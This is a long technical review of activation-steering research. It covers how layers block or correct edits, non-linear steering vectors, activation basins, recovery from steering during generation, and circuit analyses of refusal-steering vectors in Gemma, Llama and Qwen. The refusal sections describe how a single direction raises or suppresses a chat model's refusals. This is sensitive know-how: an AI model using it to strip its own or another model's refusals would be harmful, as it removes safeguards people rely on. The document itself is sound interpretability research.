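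The reasoning study also compared each shift with vectors trained for later layers, not with the vector that caused it, so the low similarities it found don't show how much the original vector still matters. The function vectors acted on one token and changed a short answer, while the reasoning vectors acted on every token of a long solution, where an early change in wording can affect everything after it. Running the subtraction test on the reasoning vectors would make the results easier to compare, but neither study did this.

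### When a layer blocks an edit

In Qwen, vectors trained at layers 23 and 24 reached only 20.9% and 21.1%, while those at layers 22 and 25 reached 35.5% and 38.2%. Sinii and colleagues traced the problem to the normalisation at the start of layer 25, since a vector trained to be added just after that step did about as well as the layer 25 vector. They don't explain why vectors from layers 0 to 22 work well despite passing through the same step. Perhaps the responses carry more of the effect by layer 25.

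An MLP can block an edit in another way. Most recent models use a gated MLP, which Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, write as

MLP(h) = W_d(φ(a_g) ⊙ a_u), where a_g = W_g h and a_u = W_u h

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and φ is the nonlinear function. A small edit Δh changes the output by about

W_d[φ′(a_g) ⊙ a_u ⊙ W_gΔh + φ(a_g) ⊙ W_uΔh]

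If φ is ReLU and a neuron's a_g is −2, then φ and its slope φ′ are both 0, so a small edit doesn't change the neuron's output. If a_g is +2, the same edit can change it.

In a follow-up blog post, Adila describes an experiment where this seemed to happen. The edit was the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's, and it worked if it moved the original model's predictions towards the fine-tuned model's. Applying the edit just before the MLP worked at many layers in Llama but did almost nothing in Gemma after layer 0. Applying it after the MLP worked in Gemma too.

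Llama's nonlinearity is SiLU and Gemma's is GELU, which flattens out faster for negative inputs. At −4, SiLU has a slope of about −0.05 and GELU about −0.0005. Adila first suspected that this flattening was suppressing the edit. But the factors that multiply the edit in the formula, φ′(a_g) ⊙ a_u and φ(a_g), were about as large in Gemma as in Llama, so the choice of nonlinearity doesn't explain the result by itself. Normalisation, the weights, or a poor match between the edit and the active neurons could also be responsible.

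The MLP may not block anything, because the edits before and after it were different vectors. Only the edit after the MLP includes the effects of fine-tuning the MLP's own weights. Also, in Adila's equations, the output of attention goes into both the residual stream and the MLP. If the experiment followed those equations, v would have stayed in Gemma's residual stream even with no response from the MLP, and v by itself was not enough.

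## One steering direction that produces four behaviours at four strengths

In November 2026, John Hewitt of Columbia University published *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026), which describes a single direction that steers a language model towards four different behaviours, depending only on the vector's length. Researchers usually choose a steering vector first and then try it at several strengths, and the paper is a counterexample to their expectation that a longer vector will give more of the same behaviour.

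### Two assumptions about directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. Hewitt tests two parts of it, in the form that Chris Olah of Anthropic gave them in 2024:

- **Intensity as scaling.** The length of a feature's vector reflects how strongly the feature is present, or how confident the model is about it. A text that might be about Monday should give a shorter "Monday" vector than one that clearly is.
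- **Composition as addition.** A model represents a combination of features by adding their vectors. Informal feedback, for example, is the "feedback" vector plus the "informal" vector.

For the first test, Hewitt trained one vector v to steer for four different tasks at four strengths. Adding α₁v steers for the first task alone, adding α₂v for the second alone, and so on up to α₄v. For the second test, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer for their own task but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task.

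Gradient descent found these vectors. The training objective rewards making example responses more likely and uses a KL divergence to penalise changing the model's predictions too much. One of the four tasks was negative sentiment. For example, when asked for a few sentences about a weekly trip to the corner shop, the model should write something that a judge model rates as negative. Hewitt chose negative over positive sentiment because ordinary responses are already slightly positive.

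### What the outputs can and can't show

Hewitt takes the results as evidence of highly non-linear processing. That may be right, but a simpler mechanism could also produce them. Suppose v contains a little of four features, and each behaviour has a score that rises in a straight line with the strength s. The scores are s, 2s − 1.5, 3s − 4 and 4s − 7.5, and the model shows whichever behaviour scores highest:

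| Strength | A | B | C | D | Behaviour shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −3.5 | A |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | B |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 5 | 4.5 | C |
| 4 | 4 | 6.5 | 8 | 8.5 | D |

Adding vectors can fail in the same way. One vector might add (1, 0, 0.8) to the scores of three behaviours, which favours the first, and another might add (0, 1, 0.8), which favours the second. Their sum adds (1, 1, 1.6), which favours the third, even though every feature scales and adds exactly as the hypothesis requires.

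This explanation only works if the behaviours compete, and a text can be negative while having many other traits. MLP neurons offer another explanation, in which a behaviour really does switch off at higher strengths. The output

ReLU(s − k + 1) − 2ReLU(s − k) + ReLU(s − k − 1)

is 1 when s = k and 0 at every other whole number. Six neurons are enough to build four such outputs, for k from 1 to 4. To distinguish the two mechanisms, a researcher could track the score for A as the strength rises. It keeps growing in the first case and returns to zero in the second.

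Under either mechanism, someone who saw only the output at strength 1 would see behaviour A and wrongly expect more of it at strength 3.

### The objection that trained vectors are unnatural

A vector made from differences of averages is computed from states that the model reaches on real text. Gradient descent can choose any direction that has the desired effect, including one that leads to off-distribution states. It has thousands of numbers to adjust, so its success in finding a strange vector may be unsurprising. On this view, Hewitt has shown that such vectors exist, but not that researchers are likely to come across one by accident.

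Hewitt replies that averages in a high-dimensional space are odd objects too, and sees no reason to call them more natural than trained vectors. Trained vectors also steer better and do less damage to the text. Hewitt argues that anyone who thinks the distinction is crucial should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples, but accepts that such a definition may exist.

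The point about performance is weaker than the rest of the reply because a trained vector, like a learned subspace, can work well even if the model doesn't ordinarily use that direction. But the objection does little to reassure people who use trained vectors because they work better, since Hewitt tested trained vectors.

### The case for approximate linearity

Hewitt accepts that networks have a surprising amount of linear structure and some directions may be truly linear. The dispute is over whether to rely on this linear structure. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), empirical work overwhelmingly supports the hypothesis, although a vector made from a limited set of examples may also capture concepts that occur alongside the intended one.

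There is also some quantitative support. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses the approximation

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

where C normalises a vector and converts it into word scores, h is the model's state and d is the steering vector. If this holds, steering should work best for concepts that the output matrix can already read from the state. For continents, the measure of readability peaked at 0.70, and steering raised the target's probability by as much as 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For concepts to do with odd and even numbers, readability stayed below 0.05 and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01. Across 130 measurements, the correlation between readability and steering was 0.507 after allowing for the layer. That is useful for choosing where to steer, but it explains only about a quarter of the remaining variance.

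Even if features were perfectly linear, they could not all be controlled separately. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in a two-dimensional space. They can't all be at right angles to each other, so moving one moves at least one other. This side effect grows with steering strength. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.05, adding 20 units of one adds a full unit along the other.

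### Plateaus around ordinary activations

Later layers often respond very little until an edit reaches a certain size. Heimersheim and Mendel's *Interim research report* (2024) described such activation plateaus in GPT-2. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found regions where small changes barely affect the output, except at the boundaries, where the output is highly sensitive. The regions became more sharply defined with more training and in larger models. *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) describes the same pattern when researchers gradually change one input's activations into another's. The later layers change little for most of the way, then change suddenly.

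The direction of an edit matters as well as its size. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated the residual stream towards a chosen direction, usually at layer 2, and recorded the angle at which a late layer's response passed a threshold. They compared directions for single concepts, such as gender or wealth, with mixtures of two. The boundary of the plateau roughly followed

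|x|^p + |y|^p = 1

where x and y are the amounts of the two directions, each as a fraction of the amount that breaks the plateau by itself. If p is 2, mixtures and single directions break it at the same rescaled length. If p is larger, an even mixture has to be longer.

The exponent was about 2.3 for concept directions across six models and about 2 for random directions. At 2.3, an even mixture has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/2.3), or about 1.05, times as long as a single direction. The later layers therefore treat concept directions differently from random ones, but only slightly.

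A high exponent doesn't guarantee that a direction is natural, so this exponent doesn't provide the definition of "natural" that Hewitt asks for. Vectors trained by gradient descent to have a large effect on later layers also scored above 2, with a mean of 2.21. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions with a high exponent turned up some that didn't behave like features.

In one case from the same study, adding vectors worked as expected. Steering Gemma-2-9B with both a poverty vector and a female vector made it continue "The other day I met someone who" with a story about a homeless woman.

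### Basins in activation space

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, propose that plateaus occur because a model's layers draw activations towards basins, regions that contain the states ordinary text produces. A small edit leaves the activation in its original basin, and later layers largely correct the change, but a larger edit can move the activation into another basin and change the model's behaviour.

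A toy example shows why size would then matter so much. Let one number represent the state, with basins at −1 and +1, and let each of three layers replace x with x(3 − x²)/2. Starting from −1:

| Size of edit | State after the edit | State three layers later | Remaining change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.995 | 0.005 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.61 | 0.39 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.61 | 1.61 |
| 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.995 | 1.995 |

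The layers almost erase the smallest edit and amplify the two largest. The slope at −1 is zero, so a first-order method would predict that no edit has any effect.

To look for basins in real models, Finlayson and colleagues took an activation x and moved it around a circle:

γ(θ) = |x|(x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

Here x̂ is the direction of x, and u is a direction at right angles to it. They ran each point on the circle through one or more layers and measured how much the vector's length grew and how fast the output moved as θ changed. Slow movement means the layers keep nearby states closer together than they do elsewhere on the circle.

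If a steering vector v is at right angles to the state and half as long, adding it turns the state by 27°. At one, two and four times the state's length, v turns it by 45°, 63° and 76°. Once v is twice as long as the state, each further doubling adds less rotation than the last, although the state keeps getting longer.

The study compared natural activations with artificial ones in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The artificial activations that were hardest to detect had the same averages and correlations as natural ones. Natural activations usually grew moderately in length, while artificial ones often shrank. In pairs with one of each, length growth at the best layer identified the natural activation 98.3% of the time in Llama, 99.7% in OLMo and 96.5% in Qwen. It worked less well at some other layers, and at layer 36 of Qwen it did no better than chance.

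Pairs of natural activations also tended to have a barrier of fast movement between them, while pairs of artificial ones usually shared a basin. Barrier height distinguished natural pairs from the hardest artificial pairs 93.8% to 98.4% of the time.

The evidence that layers correct errors is less direct. When the researchers inserted artificial activations, their growth in length gradually approached the natural rate over later layers. This shows that one property returns to normal, but not that the layers restore the information an edit changed. "Slow" movement also means slow relative to the rest of the circle, so the difference an edit makes can still grow in absolute terms. In several experiments, the researchers removed all earlier text except a start marker, which isolates the MLPs but leaves out most of what attention normally contributes.

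### Steering from one basin to another

To test this more directly, Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. Their vector was the average layer-16 activation on Chinese Wikipedia minus the average on English Wikipedia. Along this direction they saw two basins, one where the model produced English and one where it produced Chinese. If steering works by moving a state between these basins, the best strength should move each state to the slowest-moving point of the Chinese basin.

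They tested this on 10,000 tokens from English Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web text. These are the percentages of cases in which the model's most likely next token was in each script, with neutral tokens such as punctuation making up the rest:

| Choice of strength | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, other text | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | 17.2 | 18.7 | 59.2 | 58.6 |
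| Best fixed strength | 11.2 | 8.2 | 68.1 | 74.8 |
| Aimed at the basin | 10.6 | 6.6 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| Best strength for each token | 4.4 | 3.9 | 79.1 | 82.4 |

Aiming at the basin beat the best fixed strength in every column, but most of the improvement came from tuning the fixed strength. For non-Chinese tokens, it closed only 9% of the remaining gap to the best possible strength on Wikipedia, and 37% on other text. The researchers had tuned the fixed strength on Wikipedia, so the larger gain on other text is some evidence that the basins reflect how the model works. Still, the basins seem to leave much of what determines the right strength for a token unexplained.

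In a second demonstration, Llama 3 8B Instruct refused to answer "Why is the sky blue?" after only the activation for the first token of its answer was moved into a refusal basin. The activations for later tokens then mostly fell in refusal basins without further steering. Basins may not be needed to explain this persistence, because once a model has begun to write a refusal, that text makes it likely to continue refusing.

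Hewitt's vector might pass through four basins as its length increases. That would fit the results, but Finlayson and colleagues usually found one or two basins along a steering direction, and they didn't test a vector like Hewitt's.

### Recovery while writing an answer

Later layers can correct for an edit while the model computes a single token. A model can also recover over the course of an answer, because it reads the text it has already written. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain a topic and boosted an unrelated feature at every generated token. When they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain probability and boosted a feature for body positions, it began by writing about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation. The steering was still on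 during this second attempt, which included a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

The 70-billion-parameter model openly started again in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. Four smaller models improved in under 1%. Without steering, no model started again in any of 7,892 answers. These figures count only explicit restarts, so they exclude answers in which a model drifted back to the subject without comment.

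Recovery was most common at an edit strength slightly below the one at which first attempts averaged 30 out of 100. Weaker edits had little effect, while stronger ones led to repetitive text that the model rarely recovered from.

To look for a mechanism, the researchers found 26 features whose activity differed between answers that matched their questions and answers that didn't. Setting these features to zero cut the share of answers with more than one attempt from 7.4% to 5.5%, a fall of 25%. Zeroing random features with similar activity didn't reduce recovery, so the 26 features contribute to it, but they account for only part of it. About half of them were more active on mismatched answers and half on matched ones, so they don't look like a simple detector for off-topic answers.

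The off-topic text alone can prompt the model to start again, so the model doesn't need to detect the edit. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to the same model without steering, it corrected itself in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% with steering. About 95% of the corrections without steering succeeded, compared with about 50% with steering. Steering therefore seems to make restarts both rarer and less successful.

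What happens after the restart is harder to explain. The researchers scored how relevant the steered model's writing was in three situations:

| Text before the scored passage | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own off-topic attempt and restart | 54.5 |

On-topic text helps the model stay on the subject, but accounts for only about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction, or from internal mechanisms that the correction activates. Selection may also contribute. If the researchers used only episodes where the second attempt was better, they chose the passages in the last row partly for their success.

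### Testing more than one strength

Hewitt advises researchers to expect that a network may respond to any intervention in a complicated way, and to put their effort into strong evaluations. Researchers should choose methods to control or monitor models by what works best, rather than by what fits an appealing theory of representation. An earlier post, *A sober look at steering vectors for LLMs*, similarly argued for reporting side effects, including worse performance on standard benchmarks.

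*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) defines weak, intermediate and strong settings, but uses only the intermediate one when a judge model compares steered and unsteered answers to label each vector. If a vector behaved like Hewitt's, its label would be right only at that strength.

Even a careful evaluation covers only the strengths and combinations it tests, so it could miss a behaviour that appears between two tested strengths. Knowing some of the model's internal structure can help researchers decide where to test. Finlayson and colleagues, for example, used their basins to choose a strength for each token, then checked the choice by counting how often the model produced Chinese.

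## The path of a refusal vector through three chat models

Most steering studies measure a vector's effect on the output or on the state at one later layer. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, tried to follow a steering effect from the edited layer to the choice of each word. They studied refusal because Arditi and colleagues had shown in 2024 that a single direction in activation space can make a chat model more or less likely to refuse a request.

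The researchers steered one layer in each of three models: layer 15 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 of 28 in Llama 3.2 3B and layer 20 of 36 in Qwen 3 8B. They added the same vector at every token. This shifted the refusal rate by about 89 percentage points, averaged over the models and both directions of steering.

### Estimating the effect of every connection

An edge is a connection from the output of one component to the input of a later one. To measure an edge's effect exactly, a researcher has to patch it and run the model again, so measuring every edge takes a lot of compute. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, and Qwen 3 8B has 195,865 in the steered layers alone.

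Attribution patching estimates all these effects together. For an edge from u to v, the estimate is

(u′ − u)ᵀ g_v

where u′ − u is the difference in the sender's output between two runs, and g_v is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the receiver's input. This takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, however many edges there are.

Gradient-based estimates can be inaccurate for large edits because a gradient only describes very small changes. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared such estimates with exact patching and found a fairly weak correlation, with an R² of 0.27. Suppose, for example, that the logit difference is ReLU(x − 1) and an edit raises x from 0 to 2, so the true change is 1. Multiplying the change in x by the slope gives an estimate of 0 if the slope is taken at x = 0, where it is 0, and 2 if it is taken at x =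 2, where it is 1.

Hanna and colleagues instead use integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points on a straight line between the two states. In the example, the slope is 0 along the first half of the line and 1 along the second, so the average is 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 gives the right answer. The result is still an estimate for edges deep inside a network, because a sender's output may not move in a straight line when the starting state does. In their tests on GPT-2 small, circuits built from exact patching sometimes did better.

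### From two prompts to one steered answer

Circuit studies usually compare two prompts and look at a single predicted token. Steered and unsteered models can receive the same text, and they generate whole answers. Cheng and colleagues therefore average the gradient over ten steering strengths, from 5% to 95% of the full vector, and multiply that average by the change that full steering causes in the sender's output.

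To cover a whole answer, they proceed as follows:

1. Let the steered model write an answer.
2. Feed that answer to the model twice, with and without the vector.
3. At each position, find the token that each run would choose next. If the two differ, use the logit of the steered choice minus the logit of the unsteered choice. If they agree, skip the position.
4. Average the estimates over all remaining positions and answers.

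They also did this with answers from the unsteered model. In both cases they kept only prompts where steering changed whether the model refused, so the circuits describe successful steering and can't explain why steering sometimes fails.

Because both runs use the same text, the estimates cover only what the vector adds at each token. They leave out how an early word chosen under steering influences all the words after it, which is also part of the route.

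### Circuits for steered answers

To build a circuit, the researchers kept the edges with the highest estimated effects and dropped any that didn't lie on a path from the steered layer to the output. They then held all other edges at their unsteered values and increased the size of the circuit until it recovered 85% of the steering effect on the logit difference:

| Model | Edges from the steered layer on | Edges in the circuit | Share |
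|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

The edges outside the circuit had almost no effect by themselves. This is encouraging, but it covers only one case of the completeness test that Wang and colleagues used on GPT-2's name circuit. Cheng's team also used answers to the same prompts both to find the circuits and to test them, so the 85% figure may be slightly too high.

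The effect is concentrated, but 13,500 edges are far too many to read as an explanation. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) reports that 28% to 48% of upstream components were enough for 88% to 101% of the effect of refusal steering. The two results are compatible because a circuit can include many components but only a small fraction of the connections between them.

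Cheng and colleagues then compared three vectors in Gemma and Llama. They computed one as a difference of averages, trained another to make example answers more likely, and trained the third to favour one kind of answer over its opposite. The vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42, but their circuits were much alike. When two circuits differed in size, the larger contained at least about 90% of the smaller one's edges. A circuit found with one vector also recovered most of the effect of the others, while random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10%.

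The three vectors may overlap in the dimensions that matter most for steering. Most of the steering effect remained when the researchers kept only the entries with the largest estimated influence and set the other 85% to 96% to zero. The vectors had more of the kept entries in common than chance would predict.

Random circuits are an easy standard to beat, however, because a route of three edges survives only 0.8% of the time in a circuit that contains a random 20% of the edges. A better comparison would be a circuit for something other than refusal. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used the same attribution method on models that included these versions of Gemma and Llama, and found large overlaps even between unrelated tasks such as addition and science questions. On average, of the components that appeared in either of two tasks' circuits, 56% appeared in both.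 If the two circuits are the same size, about 72% of each circuit's components are also in the other.

Their circuits consist of components instead of edges, so 72% isn't directly comparable with 90%. But they found that ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. Some of the circuitry that the three refusal vectors share may therefore be used by any vector added at that layer. Cheng and colleagues didn't test a vector for another concept.

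The exact list of edges may also be unreliable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that resampling the data or changing the settings could produce very different circuits in GPT-2 small and two small Llama models. In the refusal study, circuits found with a different metric or only part of the data still mostly recovered the effect, but two circuits can perform equally well and contain different edges.

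### Where the strongest connections lead

The types of component that receive the signal are probably more reliable than any single edge. This table compares all the edges in each model with the strongest ones in its circuit (the top 100 in Gemma, 1,000 in Llama and 1,500 in Qwen):

| Edges leading to | Gemma: all | Gemma: strongest | Llama: all | Llama: strongest | Qwen: all | Qwen: strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
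| Queries and keys | 69% | 0% | 78% | 8% | 81% | 6% |
| Values | 23% | 16% | 19% | 32% | 16% | 24% |
| MLPs | 7% | 50% | 3% | 53% | 2% | 56% |
| Output | 1% | 34% | 0.3% | 8% | 0.3% | 14% |

Queries and keys determine where a head attends, and values are what it copies. Most edges in each model lead to queries and keys, but very few of the strongest do. Such edges are more common in the weaker parts of the circuits. In the full Llama circuit, about 44% of the edges, or nearly 6,000, lead to queries or keys, and most of these probably contribute little.

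MLPs receive about half of the strongest edges but at most 7% of all edges. This difference is partly because each MLP counts as one receiver, while each attention head counts separately.

### What each head copies from the vector

As Sinii and colleagues showed for their reasoning vectors, a vector s added at every position contributes the same amount, s W_V W_O, to a head's output wherever the head attends, because attention weights sum to one. Their derivation leaves out normalisation, which Cheng and colleagues include. Before attention, these models divide the vector at position j by its root mean square, R_j, and multiply each dimension by a learned constant. If s̃ is the steering vector after that multiplication, the head adds

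k_i s̃ W_V W_O, where k_i = Σ_j a_ij / R_j

Here a_ij is the attention weight from position i to position j. The direction of this contribution is fixed, and attention affects only its length. Since k_i is a weighted average of the values of 1/R_j, it can't vary much if the divisors are similar. With divisors between 20 and 25, for example, k_i is between 0.04 and 0.05 wherever the head attends. The first token may be an exception because its vector is far longer than the others in many models. A head that attends mostly to it would then add much less of the steering vector.

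This covers only the direct contribution. In later layers, steering has also changed the rest of the residual stream, and the heads copy those changes too.

### Which changes to attention survive the softmax

Adding a vector also changes the scores that determine where a head attends. The score for position i attending to position j is the dot product of a query and a key, q_i · k_j, divided by a constant that we can ignore here. Let s_Q and s_K be what the added vector contributes to every query and every key. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, expand the new score:

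(q_i + s_Q) · (k_j + s_K) = q_i · k_j + q_i · s_K + s_Q · k_j + s_Q · s_K

The softmax turns the scores for all positions j into weights, and adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged. This determines what happens to the added terms:

| Added term | Varies with j? | Effect on attention |
|---|---|---|
| q_i · s_K | No | Cancels |
| s_Q · k_j | Yes | Survives |
| s_Q · s_K | No | Cancels |

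Suppose two tokens have scores of 1 and 0, which give them 73% and 27% of the attention. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change these percentages. If we instead add s_Q · k_j, and it is 0 for the first token and 1 for the second, both scores become 1 and each token gets half the attention.

The cancellation is exact only under two simplifications, that the vector enters after normalisation and that position encoding is left out. A vector added to the residual stream enters before normalisation, so q_i · s_K is divided by R_j, which differs between tokens. All three models also use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. If the vector enters before the rotation, both of the terms that should cancel depend on the distance between the two tokens.

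So the algebra doesn't show that a steering vector leaves attention unchanged, because at least one term can redirect it. How much that matters for refusal has to be measured.

### Freezing attention and removing the vector

Cheng and colleagues measured this while the models wrote full answers. For each new token, they first ran the model without steering and saved its attention weights. They then ran it with steering, using the saved weights in every layer. They froze the values in the same way.

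Two other experiments each subtracted the steering vector only from the input to one type of component. The vector stays in the residual stream for all other components, unlike in Shih's subtraction test.

These are the losses in steering performance in percentage points, averaged over both directions of steering:

| Intervention | Gemma | Llama | Qwen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze attention weights | 4.5 | 13 | 9 | 8.83 |
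| Freeze values | 65.5 | 78 | 48.5 | 64 |
| Subtract the vector from the values' input | 47.5 | 62 | 31.5 | 47 |
| Subtract the vector from the MLPs' input | 26 | 63 | 46.5 | 45.17 |

The full effect was about 89 points. Freezing attention weights removed about a tenth of it, while freezing values removed about 72%. This is strong evidence that refusal steering works mostly by changing what heads copy, and only slightly by changing where they attend. However, the saved weights come from a run that reads the text written so far under steering, so attention could still respond to a refusal that had already begun.

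The figures for values and MLPs are harder to compare because freezing values blocks both the vector and every change that earlier layers made in response to it, while the MLP experiment removes only the vector. The MLPs still respond to everything else that has changed, and nobody froze them completely, so their total contribution could be much larger than 45 points. The two subtraction experiments are more alike, and their averages are close, but removing the vector from the values did more damage in Gemma, and removing it from the MLPs did more in Qwen.

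The losses also overlap. Freezing values removes 64 points and subtracting the vector from the MLPs' input removes 45, which together exceed the entire effect. The two paths must interact, as several of GPT-2's name-copying heads do, so the effect doesn't divide neatly into an attention share and an MLP share. As in Shih's test, subtraction may also overcorrect.

### Words in the per-head vectors

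Each head turns the steering vector into one fixed direction, so we can try to interpret that direction. Cheng and colleagues did this with the logit lens, which multiplies a vector by the model's output matrix to find the tokens it would make more likely if no further layers followed.

When the lens was applied directly to one of the trained vectors in Gemma, the top tokens were uninformative and included "disambiguazione" and "httphttps". After the same vector passed through head 1 of layer 16, the top tokens included "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety". For another head's output, they included "wouldn", "don" and "isn", the beginnings of negative contractions. In Llama, the top tokens for the output of a head in layer 15 included "forbidden", "prohibited" and "cannot".

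In Gemma, head 6 of layer 17 counteracted the steering, and its vector gave words related to harm only when the researchers reversed its sign. They suggest that a vector that produces the right concept in some heads may unavoidably produce the opposite concept in others.

The word lists are suggestive, but the researchers picked the clearest tokens from each head's top 20. The full lists are much messier. One Gemma head's list included "never" and "malignant", but also "ciudad" and "jButton". The researchers don't report lists for random vectors, so some of these heads might produce words about prohibition whatever vector passes through them. Since the lens skips all the remaining layers, it also can't show how later MLPs use the heads' output.

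The largest gap in the account is that Cheng and colleagues didn't examine what the MLPs compute. The MLPs receive about half of the strongest edges, and subtracting the refusal vector from their input removes about half of the effect. The results would fit an MLP that simply amplifies the vector or one that combines it with information about the request. The vector's route is therefore partly known, but the only computation known along it is the simple copying that the attention heads do.

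### Steering that does redirect attention

Researchers can also make attention the main route by adding a vector directly to the queries. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, compared this with steering keys and values. In their analysis, a vector added to all the values goes straight into the head's output, and one added to all the keys cancels out. A vector s_Q added to the queries multiplies the ratio of attention between tokens j and m by

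exp(s_Q · (k_j − k_m) / √d)

where d is the number of dimensions in the head. The two tokens' values don't change, so any direct effect on the head's output has to come from attending to different places.

These attention changes can be large enough to make the model less accurate. Luo and colleagues found that in texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens normally receive 80% of the attention. Query steering often moved attention away from those tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced accuracy on school maths problems from 75.2% to 22.5%, and the steered model sometimes wrote that a price was missing when it was in the question.

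They then removed the parts of the steering vector that most strongly moved attention from important tokens to unimportant ones. Accuracy recovered to 66.6%, and steering kept over 95% of its strength. But when they tried to keep attention from changing at all, most of the steering effect disappeared. Redirected attention is therefore both how query steering works and a major cause of its side effects.

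Steering strength may partly explain the contrast with refusal. Torop and colleagues found that they could steer queries three to eight times as strongly as values before the text deteriorated. A vector added to the residual stream changes both at once, so the values limit its strength, and its effect on the queries may stay small. The studies used different behaviours and mostly different models, so this is only a plausible explanation.

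The result could also depend on the behaviour being steered. A model can begin a refusal with a stock phrase without looking up specific information in the prompt, but other behaviours depend on finding the right information there. In Torop's tests of truthfulness on Llama 3.1 8B, steering queries worked better than steering values when the prompt listed the possible answers (84.4% against 79.0%), but worse when the model had to write its own (65.8% against 83.1%). Cheng and colleagues tested only refusal, at the one layer in each model where their first vector worked best. Freezing attention might weaken steering much more for a behaviour that depends on the details of the prompt, or for a vector added at an earlier layer.

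## Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku

Cheng and colleagues found that much of a refusal vector's effect passes through the MLPs, but did not determine what the MLPs do with it. Anthropic's interpretability team developed a method aimed at this gap. It replaces the MLPs with transcoder features, which people can often label, and graphs how those features influence each other and the output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method and evaluates it largely on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

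### Replacing the MLPs

The features come from a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer, as in an ordinary transcoder, but it can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later MLP. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a^ℓ and the reconstructed MLP output ŷ^ℓ are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a^1 + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

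JumpReLU keeps numbers above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training covers all the layers together but otherwise works as it does for an ordinary transcoder. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

A cross-layer transcoder makes the graphs simpler by letting features write to later layers, because models often strengthen the same information in one layer after another. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced these to features in layer 1. In graphs of one analogy about capitals, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders.

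The simpler graph may also be less accurate. With separate transcoders, Copenhagen and Denmark features appeared to reinforce each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph doesn't show. If this reinforcement happens in the original model, the shorter path describes the model poorly.

Replacing every MLP in the model with features gives a replacement model. In the 18-layer model, the best replacement's top token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard because the researchers kept only those where the original's prediction was correct with less than 80% confidence. Even so, errors build up across layers, and the replacement is too inaccurate to study in place of the original.

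### A linear graph for one prompt

The researchers therefore build a "local" replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, then freeze the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from that run. They also add an error term at every layer and token, equal to the real MLP output minus the reconstructed one.

The local replacement then gives exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt. The error terms make up any difference, however bad the transcoder is, so the match isn't evidence that the features explain anything.

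The benefit is that the only nonlinear step left is each feature's JumpReLU. The influence of a source feature s on a later feature t is

w(s→t) = a_s Σ_ℓ d_(s,ℓ)ᵀ J_ℓ e_t

Here a_s is the source's activation, d_(s,ℓ) is the vector the source writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the direction that activates the target. J_ℓ is a Jacobian from layer ℓ to the target's layer. It includes the residual stream and the frozen attention heads but skips the MLPs. The sum runs from the source's layer to the one just before the target's.

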